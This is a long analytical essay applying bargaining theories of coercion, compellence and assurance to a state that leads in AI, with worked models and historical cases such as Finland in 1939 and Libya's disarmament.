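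Strength does reduce refusals once the coercer is demanding everything. With *c* at 0.2 and *K* at 0.4, the coercer reaches that point when *p* is 0.9. At higher values of *p* its demand can't grow, and the target refuses only if *k* is less than 1 − *p*. The chance of refusal is (1 − *p*)/*K*, which falls from 25 per cent when *p* is 0.9 to 12.5 per cent at 0.95 and zero when victory is certain. Aschenbrenner's expectation that rivals would have to "come to the table" fits the case where the leader is almost sure to win.

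The same thing happens at lower levels of strength if the coercer keeps its demand fixed at, say, 0.8. The target refuses 75 per cent of the time when *p* is 0.5 and 25 per cent of the time when *p* is 0.7, and it always accepts once *p* reaches 0.8. A leader can undo this effect by widening its demands. If it adds other issues until the good is worth twice as much, the costs of war are half as large relative to the good. With *p* at 0.95, the chance that the target refuses to surrender everything rises from 12.5 per cent back to 25 per cent.

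This makes the record of past threats hard to interpret. A political scientist writing on the blog Duck of Minerva imagines a strong challenger that would win 80 per cent of a disputed territory in a war and a weak one that would win 20. The strong one demands 90 per cent and the weak one 30, and each has an even chance that the target will give in. A count of successful threats would show no advantage for the strong state, although it would end up with far more land. Measuring the value of strength would require knowing the size of each demand, and the political scientist doubts that anyone has a good measure of who gets what.

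### Why governments can't simply ask each other

In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland to protect Leningrad against a possible German attack. Stalin wanted a naval base at Hanko, a new border on the Karelian Isthmus, anchorage rights in Finnish ports and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes how Soviet negotiators spent months trying to discover what Finland would concede, at one stage pointing to a map and repeatedly asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. Stalin moderated some of his demands but passed up several chances to accept Finnish counteroffers, and on 30 November his army invaded. After more than three months of fighting, which killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had first demanded.

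The Finns had good reason to keep quiet, because naming an island they could spare would have invited Stalin to start his demands there. Fearon shows that this problem is general by adding a stage to the model in which the target can announce how willing it is to fight. Weak and tough targets would both choose whichever announcement brought the smallest demand, so the coercer learns nothing useful from it. The size of the demand and the risk of war stay the same.

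Other states will believe a warning only if it involves a sacrifice or risk that a less determined state would avoid. Governments can mobilise troops, sign alliances or stake their reputation at home, though some of these steps make war more likely. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but this verbal warning had little effect. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

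Governments hide their strength as well as their resolve. If both players in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy them both. Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same information shouldn't disagree like this, so one of them must know something the other doesn't. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia would not have believed a mere claim of strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat Japan. Japan offered compromises, Russia made no real concessions, and Japan attacked.

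Secrecy explains only part of what went wrong in Finland. Stalin also misjudged his own side, since he expected to defeat the Finns easily. In the worked example, a coercer whose costs are 0.2 does best with a demand that has a 25 per cent chance of refusal. If it believes its costs are only 0.05, it will make a demand with a 44 per cent chance of refusal. Another explanation, from Fearon, is that the Finns feared Stalin would use the new bases and islands to press for more. They would have had that fear even if both sides had known each other's resolve perfectly.

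If private information causes wars, it is hard to predict which crises will end in one. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A leader could make its best available demand and still end up at war.

### When a stronger state takes bigger risks

Sechser concludes that greater power can make threats fail more often. His target is one of two types. War would cost a weak target more than a tough one, so a weak target will concede more to avoid it. The coercer knows only how likely it is that the target is tough. It can make a low demand, equal to *p* plus the tough target's cost, which both types accept. It can also make a high demand, equal to *p* plus the weak target's cost, which a tough target refuses. It prefers the high demand if the probability that the target is tough is below

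(weak target's cost − tough target's cost) ÷ (coercer's cost + weak target's cost).

Suppose war would inflict losses of 0.15 on a weak target, 0.05 on a tough one and 0.1 on the coercer. The coercer then makes the high demand if it thinks the target is less than 40 per cent likely to be tough. Sechser assumes that as a state grows more powerful, it can inflict more damage and suffers less. If the coercer's losses halve and both of the target's possible losses double, the threshold rises to 57 per cent. Sechser treats every initial probability of facing a tough target as equally likely, which makes the overall chance of failure half the square of the threshold. In this example, it rises from 8 per cent to about 16 per cent.

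In another version of the model, the coercer may return with a second demand. A weak target then has a reason to refuse the first demand and accept a war, because the coercer will think it is tough and ask for less next time. The model also implies that threats succeed more often against targets with a reputation for resolve, since coercers ask less of them.

Sechser's result looks different from the earlier one mainly because he lets the costs of war change with power. Neither model's formula for the chance of refusal contains *p*, as long as the coercer demands less than the whole good. The simpler model holds *c* and *K* fixed while *p* rises, so the chance of refusal stays the same. If a stronger coercer also had a lower *c* or faced a target with a higher *K*, that model would predict more refusals too. Sechser also assumes that the costs to weak and tough targets grow in proportion.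 Doubling costs of 0.05 and 0.15 widens the difference between them from 0.1 to 0.2, so the coercer has more to gain from betting that the target is weak.

His conclusion applies only while the coercer can still demand more. Once *p* plus the tough target's cost reaches 1, both types would surrender the whole good, so the coercer has no riskier demand to make. If that cost is 0.1, this happens when *p* reaches 0.9. Greater power could therefore make threats fail more often over much of the range of *p*, then succeed almost every time near the top.

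Slantchev's *Military Threats* reaches a more favourable result for powerful states by modelling how a coercer prepares for war. Mobilising an army is expensive, so it shows that the coercer is serious, and it also improves the coercer's chances if war comes. Powerful states can therefore mobilise to get better terms while reducing the risk of war. But they may have to mobilise far more force than the dispute seems to warrant, and some will decide that they would do better to fight. Mobilisation is more useful to a leader that has turned its AI into drones and missiles it can deploy in public than to one whose advantage is a secret cyberweapon, because the second has much less to mobilise.

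### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the two sides can divide the good. Fearon thinks that few issues are indivisible, because states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. A demand to halt an AI programme could be reduced to a limit on the size of data centres. But a government can't partly comply with a demand for its own removal, and money is poor compensation for rulers who expect to be imprisoned or killed.

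Domestic politics can prevent a settlement even when one is available. The model treats each state as a single person, but a ruler may refuse a deal that would be good for the country because he would lose his job by accepting it. Leaders who don't suffer the harms of war themselves may also be too willing to start one. *The Puzzle of War*, a post on the EA Forum, adds honour, hatred and sacred values to the causes of war. A government that would not give up a holy city, or national independence, for anything in return has no *k* that a coercer could usefully estimate.

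Sechser acknowledges that his version omits third parties. Stalin worried that Britain, France or the United States might come to Finland's aid. A state that leads in AI would also have to consider its rival's allies, and its own allies might refuse to support an extreme demand. The rival may worry that giving in to one state would encourage others to make demands.

The model also assumes that whoever wins the war gets the good, a simplification that matters particularly for AI. The assumption is reasonable if the good is an island, which an army can occupy. But for a demand that needs the rival's cooperation, such as common rules for AI, *p* has to mean the probability that war would bring about the political result, which could be much lower than the probability of winning on the battlefield. Patricia Sullivan's research similarly finds, according to a reader's comment on Duck of Minerva,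 that military capability strongly predicts success when a state can reach its goal by brute force, but matters very little when the target has to change its behaviour.

### How AI could affect strength, costs and information

An AI lead could change each part of the model separately. Better weapons or planning would raise *p*. If the rival knows about the improvement, this gives the leader better terms without changing the chance of refusal, as long as the leader demands less than the whole good. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between AI systems and humanity. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the war would involve new kinds of weapons. Two states would face the same difficulty, although they could draw on more experience of each other.

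Such disagreement is more dangerous when the losses from war are small. No bargaining range remains if the leader rates its chances of winning more than *c* + *k* higher than the rival does. Suppose the leader thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the rival puts that chance at 50 per cent, and *k* is 0.2. If the leader's losses from war (*c*) would be 0.2, it will settle for anything above 0.6 and the rival will concede up to 0.7, so a deal is possible. If AI reduces those losses to 0.05, the leader will want at least 0.75, and the two can't agree.

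AI could lower *c* by replacing the leader's soldiers with machines, or raise *K* by giving the leader more ways to hurt the target. Either change encourages riskier demands. But precise attacks might also spare the target's cities and so lower *K*. If *c* and *K* both fall by half, the chance of refusal stays at 25 per cent, but the best demand falls from 0.6 to 0.55 because the target has less to fear. The prospect of retaliation raises *c* and makes the leader less willing to gamble. With *p* at 0.5 and *K* at 0.4, a leader that expects war to cost it 0.4 or more will ask only for 0.5. If it expects to lose more than 0.5, its threat to fight isn't credible.

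Better intelligence about resolve is the change most likely to make threats succeed. In the starting case, the coercer knows only that *k* lies between 0 and 0.4. If AI systems that analyse intercepted messages and military preparations narrowed this range to between 0.15 and 0.25, the average would still be 0.2, but the best demand would rise from 0.6 to 0.65 and every target would accept it. This would remain the best demand even if *c* fell to 0.05, so good intelligence could remove the incentive to risk war that a lower *c* creates.

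AI may be of limited help to a coercer trying to learn how much a rival government would sacrifice. The rival may not know this itself until it has to choose, in which case spies could not find out beforehand. If its leaders suspect surveillance, they can also stage conversations to sound determined. If AI helps states deceive each other as much as it helps them spy, the coercer's uncertainty might not shrink at all.

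The bargaining model stops being useful when one side is far stronger than the other. For this reason, Goldstein excludes AI systems that are vastly stronger than humans, and compares such a conflict to people stepping on an anthill. If *p* is close to 1 and *c* is close to 0, the leader can take nearly everything and lose almost nothing. It then has little to gain from a settlement, so the target has to hope the leader prefers one for other reasons.

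### Threatening with a weapon nobody has seen

A leader can't get better terms from a weapon its rival doesn't know about. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces the problem through the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy the world if the country is attacked, but hasn't yet announced it when an American bomber is on its way. Announcing many real weapons, however, lets the rival start preparing a defence. A cyberweapon, for example, may depend on a software flaw that the rival could repair within days.

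Suppose, in the model, that a secret capability raises the leader's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, but the rival still believes it is 0.5. With *c* at 0.2 and *K* at 0.4, the leader's best demand is 0.75, and the rival refuses it 62.5 per cent of the time. If the leader reveals the capability and the rival's countermeasures reduce the leader's chance of winning to 0.65, the best demand is still 0.75, but the chance of refusal falls to 25 per cent. The leader's expected result improves slightly, from about 0.66 to 0.68. If countermeasures would reduce its chance of winning below about 0.63, the leader does better by keeping the secret and accepting the higher risk of war.

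This example assumes that the rival doesn't treat the large demand as a sign of hidden strength. A perfectly rational rival might, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which a government concluded from an opponent's firmness that its own chances of winning a war were lower.

States do sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to do so when the capability can be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. Jensen argues in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that disclosure may be useful in a crisis as a substitute for military action, as a way to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, and as compensation for weakness on the battlefield. Mahnken's case studies in *Selective Disclosure* include two American stealth aircraft. The United States kept the F-117 secret for years after it entered service, but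 it showed the B-2 bomber to the public in 1988, before its first flight. An enemy can't learn how to detect a stealth aircraft just by seeing it, so disclosing one gives away less than disclosing a software flaw.

An AI leader could try to show what its systems can do in general without revealing any particular weapon. Published tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated supply-chain attacks, already do some of this. A rival with much to lose might still doubt that the results apply to its own military networks. The leader could provide better proof by disabling a real but less important system. This would reveal the flaw it used, but the leader would lose little if its AI could find new flaws faster than the rival repaired old ones. But after a successful attack on a power grid, the rival would not know whether the leader could also disable its missiles.

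## Why threats by much stronger states are often refused

The bargaining model predicts that a stronger coercer will get better terms, but not that more of its threats will succeed. States have often refused threats from much stronger ones. Political scientists disagree about why, and their explanations have different implications for a state that leads in AI.

### How often targets comply

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which at least one state explicitly demanded that another change something material, such as its control of a piece of land, and threatened military force if it refused. The dataset excludes threats made during a war, threats against rebels or terrorists, and demands that a state accept something that had already happened. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey both planted flags on the same Aegean island and warned each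 other to drop their claims. Neither warning counts, because the other side could have complied by doing nothing. The dataset does include threats that may have been bluffs or pretexts for war, because targets often can't tell at the time whether a threat is sincere.

He counts a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand, which happened in 87 episodes (41.4 per cent). The American threat against Iraq in 1990 therefore counts as a failure, although the coalition later achieved its aim by force. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works*, a 2025 book chapter, puts the success rate of compellence at 35 per cent.

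| Type of episode | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its armed forces than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger mobilised or displayed its forces | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger did not | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger was a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| Challenger was not | 145 | 42.1% |

Stronger challengers did worse than weaker ones, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Challengers with nuclear weapons also did poorly against targets without them. Threats accompanied by displays of force succeeded more often, but this may be partly because governments are more willing to mobilise when they are serious. The figures give little support to some theorists' view that democracies make more believable threats because voters punish leaders who back down.

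Sechser warns that these simple comparisons of two groups are no substitute for a statistical analysis that accounts for several influences at once.

### Why compellence is harder than deterrence

Schelling argued that compellence is difficult because the state making the threat may have to start the violence. A state that wants to deter an invasion can station troops on the border and leave the invader to decide whether to begin a war, but a state that wants to compel has to act if the target does nothing, and the target may doubt that it will. The political scientists Barry Posen and Robert Art give two further reasons. Posen notes that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands in a way that yielding to deterrence does not, and Art emphasises the pain and humiliation of giving in. Psychologists have also found that people tend to mind losing something they already have more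 than they value gaining the same thing. All four reasons would apply if the United States demanded that China close its largest AI data centres.

The evidence that compellence fails more often than deterrence is weaker than the claim's wide acceptance suggests. Sechser compares the 41.4 per cent success rate he found for compellent threats with two studies of deterrent threats meant to protect another state from attack, which found rates of 59 and 50 per cent. He calls the comparison tentative because states may use the two kinds of threat in different circumstances. It is also hard to know whether deterrence has worked, since the other side may never have planned to attack, and counting such cases as successes makes deterrence look too effective. But some of the most effective deterrent threats never have to be stated, so they don't appear in the data.

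The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) combines both kinds of coercion. It covers more than 100 incidents between 1991 and 2018 in which the United States used its armed forces short of war to influence another government. These attempts failed as often as they succeeded, although the United States was the only superpower for most of the period.

### Fear of the next demand

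*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that weak states often refuse threats to protect their reputations. Besides what it concedes now, a target that gives in may lose more in later disputes because it has shown that it can be pushed. A challenger that understood this could demand less or offer something in return, and even a target worried about its reputation would then accept. Sechser argues that powerful challengers are more likely to underestimate this worry and so offer too little. Their power also makes the worry more reasonable, because a state that can easily make one threat can easily make another.

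In Sechser's model with a second demand, a weak target may refuse the first demand in order to seem tough. Suppose the coercer has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost a weak target 15% of the disputed good's value and a tough target 5%. A weak target that expects no further dispute will give up as much as 65% of the good. If it thinks there is an even chance of a second dispute over something just as valuable, it will give up no more than 60%.

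Sechser's main example is Finland in 1939. Stalin offered a larger but less valuable area of Soviet land as compensation, and the Finns still refused. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania received Soviet threats the same autumn and let the Red Army set up bases on their territory. The Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer, whereas Finland lost land in the war that followed but remained independent. The Finns therefore had good reason to fear Stalin's next demand, but the Baltic governments had similar reasons and gave in. Their countries were harder to defend than Finland, which suggests that a target may comply despite such fears if it sees no chance of resisting successfully.

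The Finnish case also doesn't isolate the effect of reputation, because the Finns may have feared the bases themselves, and Stalin was overconfident. Sechser (2022), in *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, compares the Winter War with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Both wars followed unsuccessful threats by a much stronger state, and in both the defenders did far better than the invader had planned for. A coercer that expects an easy victory has little reason to moderate its demands, even if it understands what the target fears.

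Backing down also may not damage a state's reputation. Sechser notes that several scholars have found that states often don't look weak after giving in. His explanation is that a cautious coercer may ask for so little that even a tough target would accept, so the coercer learns nothing from the concession. The target might still refuse because it fears for its reputation, even if that fear is exaggerated.

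This explanation fits a demand to halt an AI programme particularly well, because a rival that agreed would both fall further behind and show that it could be coerced. A leader that considered only the current balance of power would probably underestimate how much compensation or assurance the rival would want.

### Cheap force and doubts about persistence

In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that the United States has trouble coercing weak states because using force has become too easy for it. Her summary of the book, *Cheap Threats Has Arrived* (2016), attributes this ease to fighting without conscripts, hiring private contractors, striking from a distance with precise bombs and drones, and borrowing money to pay for wars. These methods shield most Americans from the effects of fighting.

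Pfundstein Chamberlain's argument relies on costly signals, the sacrifices and risks that only a determined state would accept. If the United States can attack a weak state with little risk or sacrifice, it might do so over an issue it barely cares about, so the attack reveals little about how long it would keep fighting. She finds that the United States always carries out its compellent threats, so its targets don't need to doubt that it will attack. They expect it to give up when continuing requires greater sacrifice. Her case studies of Iraq and Libya suggest that both Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi bet on this. Both miscalculated, since American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 and overthrew Saddam in 2003, and Libyan rebels with NATO air support overthrew Qaddafi in 2011.

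In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser questions her evidence. She reports that American threats succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards, but these rates come from only 11 Cold War cases and eight later ones. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a difference this large about a fifth of the time.

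He also disputes three of her Cold War successes. One is a nuclear threat that is supposed to have made China accept an armistice in Korea in 1953, although there is no evidence that China ever received it. Another is the American naval deployment during Syria's invasion of Jordan in 1970. Sechser thinks it was meant to deter the Soviet Union, and that mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks. The third is the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, after which Hanoi signed an agreement almost identical to one it had accepted three months before. If all three count as failures, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent. Sechser admits that these cases are ambiguous, but small changes in classification are enough to remove the pattern.

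His other criticism is that the theory doesn't explain why a target would expect the United States to stop. If using force is such a small burden, the United States can easily continue. Sechser thinks the real problem is that the burden is still too large. Air strikes require little sacrifice from the United States, but a long ground war would require a great deal, and its adversaries know that it wants to avoid one. President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya in 2011. In Sechser's view, Qaddafi correctly saw that American resolve was limited.

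The Stimson Center's findings fit Sechser's version better. Moving forces into a region from outside made success more likely, probably because it put people and equipment at risk. Against weak targets, however, aircraft and ships helped, while ground troops made success less likely. If weak states only needed to see the United States put more at stake, ground troops should have worked better. The study suggests that weak targets doubted the United States would accept the deaths of its soldiers. Against strong targets, ground troops helped, while aircraft and ships did not.

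These results are associations too. The United States may send troops to the most difficult confrontations, which would make troops look less effective than they are. The same problem affects the study's finding that military coercion worked less well when the United States also imposed sanctions.

### When the target has more at stake

A simpler explanation is that the target often cares more about the issue than the coercer does. The political scientist Phil Haun attributes many American failures to demands for regime change or for valuable territory in the target's homeland. A government that agrees to such a demand may lose power, whereas the United States can usually tolerate a refusal. The Stimson Center also finds that coercion is less likely to succeed when American officials don't understand the target's values and goals.

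Differences in how much each side cares about an issue can also help explain why weaker challengers did better in Sechser's data. A great power with forces around the world can make threats over issues that matter only moderately to it. A weak state takes a serious risk when it threatens a stronger one, so it will probably do so only over something very important. In 1922, for example, Turkey threatened British, French and Italian forces occupying territory it claimed. All three were great powers, but they had little desire to fight another war so soon after 1918. The armistice that October gave Turkey eastern Thrace.

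Researchers can easily explain any refusal afterwards by saying that the target must have cared more than the state threatening it. To test that explanation, they need evidence from before the threat of how much the target cared. Reasonable indicators are how far the disputed territory is from the capital and whether the target's rulers are directly threatened, though governments sometimes fight hard over places of little obvious value.

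By these indicators, most of the large demands an AI leader might make would face strong resistance. A Chinese government that regarded advanced AI as essential to its future security would have as much at stake as the leader. But a leader that believed its rival's AI might threaten its survival would also be highly motivated, unlike the United States in Libya. An AI race could differ in this respect from recent failures of American coercion.

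### Threats that nobody has to make

The most serious objection to all these comparisons is that explicit threats are not a random sample of disputes. A weak state that expects to lose may give in before anyone threatens it, or may never start the dispute. Sechser's data record only explicit demands, so they omit these successes for the stronger state. The remaining targets were unusually determined, doubted the coercer's strength or had some other reason to hold out.

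Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes, and the other side gives in without an explicit threat in 60 of them. The strong state makes threats in the remaining 40, and 14 targets comply, a success rate of 35 per cent. A weak state also has 100 disputes, and the other side gives in without an explicit threat in ten. Because it fears war, the weak state makes threats in only 20 of the others, choosing those where it expects to succeed, and 12 targets comply, a success rate of 60 per cent. Yet the strong state gets what it wants in 74 disputes and the weak one in only 22.

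Fearon found a similar effect in studies of deterrence. An alliance should make an attack on a country less likely, but once a crisis has begun, deterrence can fail more often if the country has an ally. A challenger that started a crisis despite knowing about the alliance was probably more determined than most.

Success rates also don't account for the size of the demand. This matters especially for the United States, which may be so rich and secure that it can make demands it knows could fail, as Duck of Minerva points out. Sechser records what kind of demand each challenger made. Territory was an issue in 123 episodes, policy in 99 and the target's leadership in 23. But two territorial demands can differ enormously in value, so we can't tell from these categories whether stronger states asked for more.

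The objection defeats the claim that military power makes coercion less effective overall. It doesn't establish the opposite claim, that powerful states obtain a great deal without making threats, because nobody has a reliable count of disputes that ended quietly or never began. It also gives an AI leader limited reason for optimism if its rival has already refused to yield. If China kept building data centres despite a visible American lead, an American ultimatum would resemble the threats in Sechser's data, which were made to states that had already held out against a stronger power.

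### How far the record applies to an AI leader

Sechser's data are strong evidence that a military advantage of the usual size doesn't reliably make a resisting state give in. They can't show how a target would respond to a state that was almost certain to win, because he divides episodes by which side spent more on its armed forces. A state that spent slightly more than its target is in the same group as one that spent 50 times as much. Spending is also a rough measure of what either side could do in a particular war.

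Few of the threats were against states comparable to China. The 210 episodes contain 242 pairs of challenger and target, because some episodes had several challengers. The target was a major power in only 36 pairs. Both sides were major powers in 20, several of which occurred before nuclear weapons existed. The data also end before China became a close economic competitor of the United States. *Contra Schelling* argues that the spread of power and the growing connections between issues have since made it harder for the strongest states to coerce others.

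There is little good evidence that an AI leader could make its threats more believable by carrying one out against a minor state. Pfundstein Chamberlain found no sign that targets decide whether to comply by looking at how the United States acted in earlier crises. A University of Virginia article reports that Sechser has also found that following through on threats brings few reputational benefits and considerable reputational harm. A demonstration could still convince a rival that an unfamiliar weapon works, but not necessarily that the leader would use it in a more dangerous dispute.

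### Autonomous forces and the credibility of threats

Autonomous weapons would extend the method of fighting that Pfundstein Chamberlain describes. A leader with large numbers of AI-controlled aircraft, ships and ground vehicles could attack while risking few of its own soldiers. By her reasoning, the target would then learn even less about the leader's resolve from its threats. The target would expect an attack but might still believe that the leader would lose interest before achieving its aim.

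Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that drones reduce the lives, money and political support a state loses by using force. At the time, a Reaper drone cost about $12 million, a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter, and keeping one American service member in Afghanistan cost about $2.1 million a year. A state can keep up a cheap campaign for a long time, and the target knows this. An expensive deployment shows that a government is willing to begin a war, but not that its voters will still support the war after many deaths.

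Her later article, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, reports a survey of 259 foreign military officers, who found costly signals less convincing than theorists had assumed. It adds that drones can make punishment more certain by striking precisely, which may affect an adversary psychologically. The officers were students at American military colleges between 2015 and 2017, according to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. They were experienced but were not rulers deciding whether to give up something vital, and such colleges mostly admit officers from countries on good terms with the United States.

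Low costs make a campaign easier to continue, but also easier to abandon, because a government that has lost few soldiers has less to justify. Which effect matters more depends on whether autonomous forces can achieve the leading state's whole aim or only begin the attack. Suppose drones could destroy China's data centres, but inspectors or occupying troops were needed to stop China from rebuilding them. China could accept the first losses and wait, because the next stage would still be expensive for the leading state. Sechser's point that force is not cheap enough would then apply. If autonomous forces could also find and destroy every new data centre for years at little cost, China would have less reason to wait. The United States sustained a campaign of drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2018, but mainly to kill militants, not to make a government comply.

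Zegart's argument is strongest when the coercer has armed drones and the target doesn't, because then only the target suffers much. China has its own drones and could build autonomous forces to counter the leader's. It could also retaliate against the leader's economy or, at the extreme, its cities, and replacing soldiers with machines would do little to reduce those losses.

Machines may also be less useful than soldiers for convincing a strong adversary that a state is committed. During the Cold War, American troops in Germany served as a tripwire, since a Soviet invasion would have killed many of them and made it hard for the United States to stay out of the war. A garrison of machines wouldn't put a government under the same pressure. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off. He said it would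 have made a big difference if someone had been on board the drone.

A leader could try to make up for this by ordering its machines to attack automatically if a deadline passed. Zegart explains such commitments with a game of chicken, in which a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window is likely to win because he can no longer swerve. But the rival would have to believe that nobody could cancel the order, and software can be changed in secret much more easily than a steering wheel can be replaced. If the order were irreversible, the leader could not stop the attack even if the rival conceded at the last minute.

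## Why the stronger side must also promise restraint

Even a threat that nobody doubts can fail if the target expects to be punished whether or not it complies. Suppose the target would lose *V* by meeting a demand and *H* if punished. It expects punishment with probability *t* if it refuses and *a* if it complies. Complying is better if *V* + *aH* is less than *tH*, so the stronger side can obtain only concessions that the target values at less than (*t* − *a*) × *H*.

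With *H* at 100, *t* at 0.7 and *a* at 0.1, the target will give up anything worth less than 60. If the coercer becomes stronger, *t* might rise to 0.9, but if *a* also rises to 0.5, the target will give up only things worth less than 40.

In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threats believable tend to make its assurances less believable. He gives three reasons why targets fear punishment even after complying. The coercer may keep up the pressure because it has other demands. Another state may punish the target even if the coercer is satisfied. And a concession can reveal information that invites more threats. For example, inspectors who came to check that China had stopped training large AI models would also learn where its best chips were.

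Governments seem to give assurances much less attention than threats. Pauly counted both in the US National Security Strategies published since 1987 and found, on average, 13 times as many threats as assurances.

### Testing whether power weakens assurances

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less credible, because a state that is likely to win a war is more willing both to carry out its threat and to return with another demand. In Sechser's account of Goliath's curse, the target refuses to concede in order to look tough. Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the target expects more demands whatever it does and so may as well keep what it has. They cite research finding that Mao Zedong dismissed American promises of restraint after US forces crossed into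 North Korea in October 1950 because he had concluded that war with the United States was inevitable.

They argue that a powerful state can compensate with a reputation for restraint, which it earns by leaving targets alone after they comply. To test this, they surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018 about an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu Islands. China promises peaceful relations if Washington agrees and threatens "active measures" if not.

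The researchers randomly varied two details. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept to a deal with Vietnam over other islands, and others that it had later pressed Vietnam for more.

| Average effect on respondents' answers | Chinese military superiority | Chinese record of restraint |
|---|---|---|
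| Belief that China would carry out its threat (5-point scale) | +0.40 | No clear effect |
| Belief that China would leave US forces alone if Washington complied (5-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist the demand (4-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Chinese superiority weakened the assurance but strengthened the threat more, so overall it made respondents readier to give in. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for extra power to make the threat more believable. If a target is already nearly certain that the threat is real, more power might mainly weaken the assurance. An AI leader could easily face such a target, but the experiment didn't test that case.

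The effect on assurances was also small, with military superiority explaining less than 1 per cent of the variation in how far respondents trusted China's promise. The respondents were ordinary citizens giving advice about islands that another country administers, whereas a government facing an AI leader might be deciding about its own survival.

### Libya's bargain

North Korean and Iranian officials have cited Libya as evidence that giving up a nuclear programme is dangerous. Muammar Qaddafi began seeking nuclear weapons in 1970. In *They Will Laugh at Us*, his chapter on Libya, Pauly argues that American pressure failed until 1998 because the United States wanted Qaddafi gone, which left him nothing useful to concede. The United States and Britain then separated their demands. The United Nations would lift its sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner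 over Lockerbie, Scotland, while American sanctions would depend on Libya's weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

Stronger threats alone did not end Libya's nuclear programme. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Qaddafi took the danger of an American attack more seriously, but he also paid the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

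Secret talks about the weapons began in March 2003. In October, American and British intelligence seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya and confronted the Libyans privately. Qaddafi's son Seif later said that this discretion had convinced his father that the Americans and British weren't looking for a pretext for war. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein in December, Qaddafi hesitated again, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned to reassure him. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

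In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored diplomatic relations. It never gave Libya the formal security guarantee Libya had asked for, but Britain signed a letter in 2006 promising not to use force against Libya's territory or political independence. Five years later, the United States and Britain took part in the air campaign that helped rebels overthrow and kill Qaddafi. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, memoirs by President Obama and his advisers suggest that the 2003 bargain played no part in their decision. Most of those who favoured intervention were trying to prevent a massacre.

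George W. Bush's administration credited the invasion of Iraq with making Qaddafi give in. Pauly objects that the talks started before the invasion and that Saddam's capture nearly ended them. He rates the American threat as equally credible and severe in March and December 2003, so by his account only the assurance had improved. But he made these ratings knowing the outcome, and Saddam's quick defeat in April may have frightened Qaddafi more than the prospect of war had. The evidence best fits the view that Qaddafi gave in because of both the threat and the assurance.

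The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, emphasises that Libya's programme was failing anyway. If so, Libya gave up little, although Seif and the head of the programme believed they had been five years from a weapon. She also found that Libyan officials already felt cheated in 2005 and 2006, well before the uprising, because the economic benefits had disappointed them.

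Whether Qaddafi had reason in 2011 to regret the deal depends on what would have happened without it. If Libya could never have built a bomb, keeping the programme might not have saved him. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* points out that disarmament spared the world a nuclear danger during Libya's later chaos, but that benefited everyone except Qaddafi. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* reports that North Korea called the deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country".

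Ukraine has a similar grievance. It sought a binding American guarantee in return for giving up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. According to HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, Ukraine received an essentially non-binding "security assurance" from the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

### Why a growing lead makes promises harder to believe

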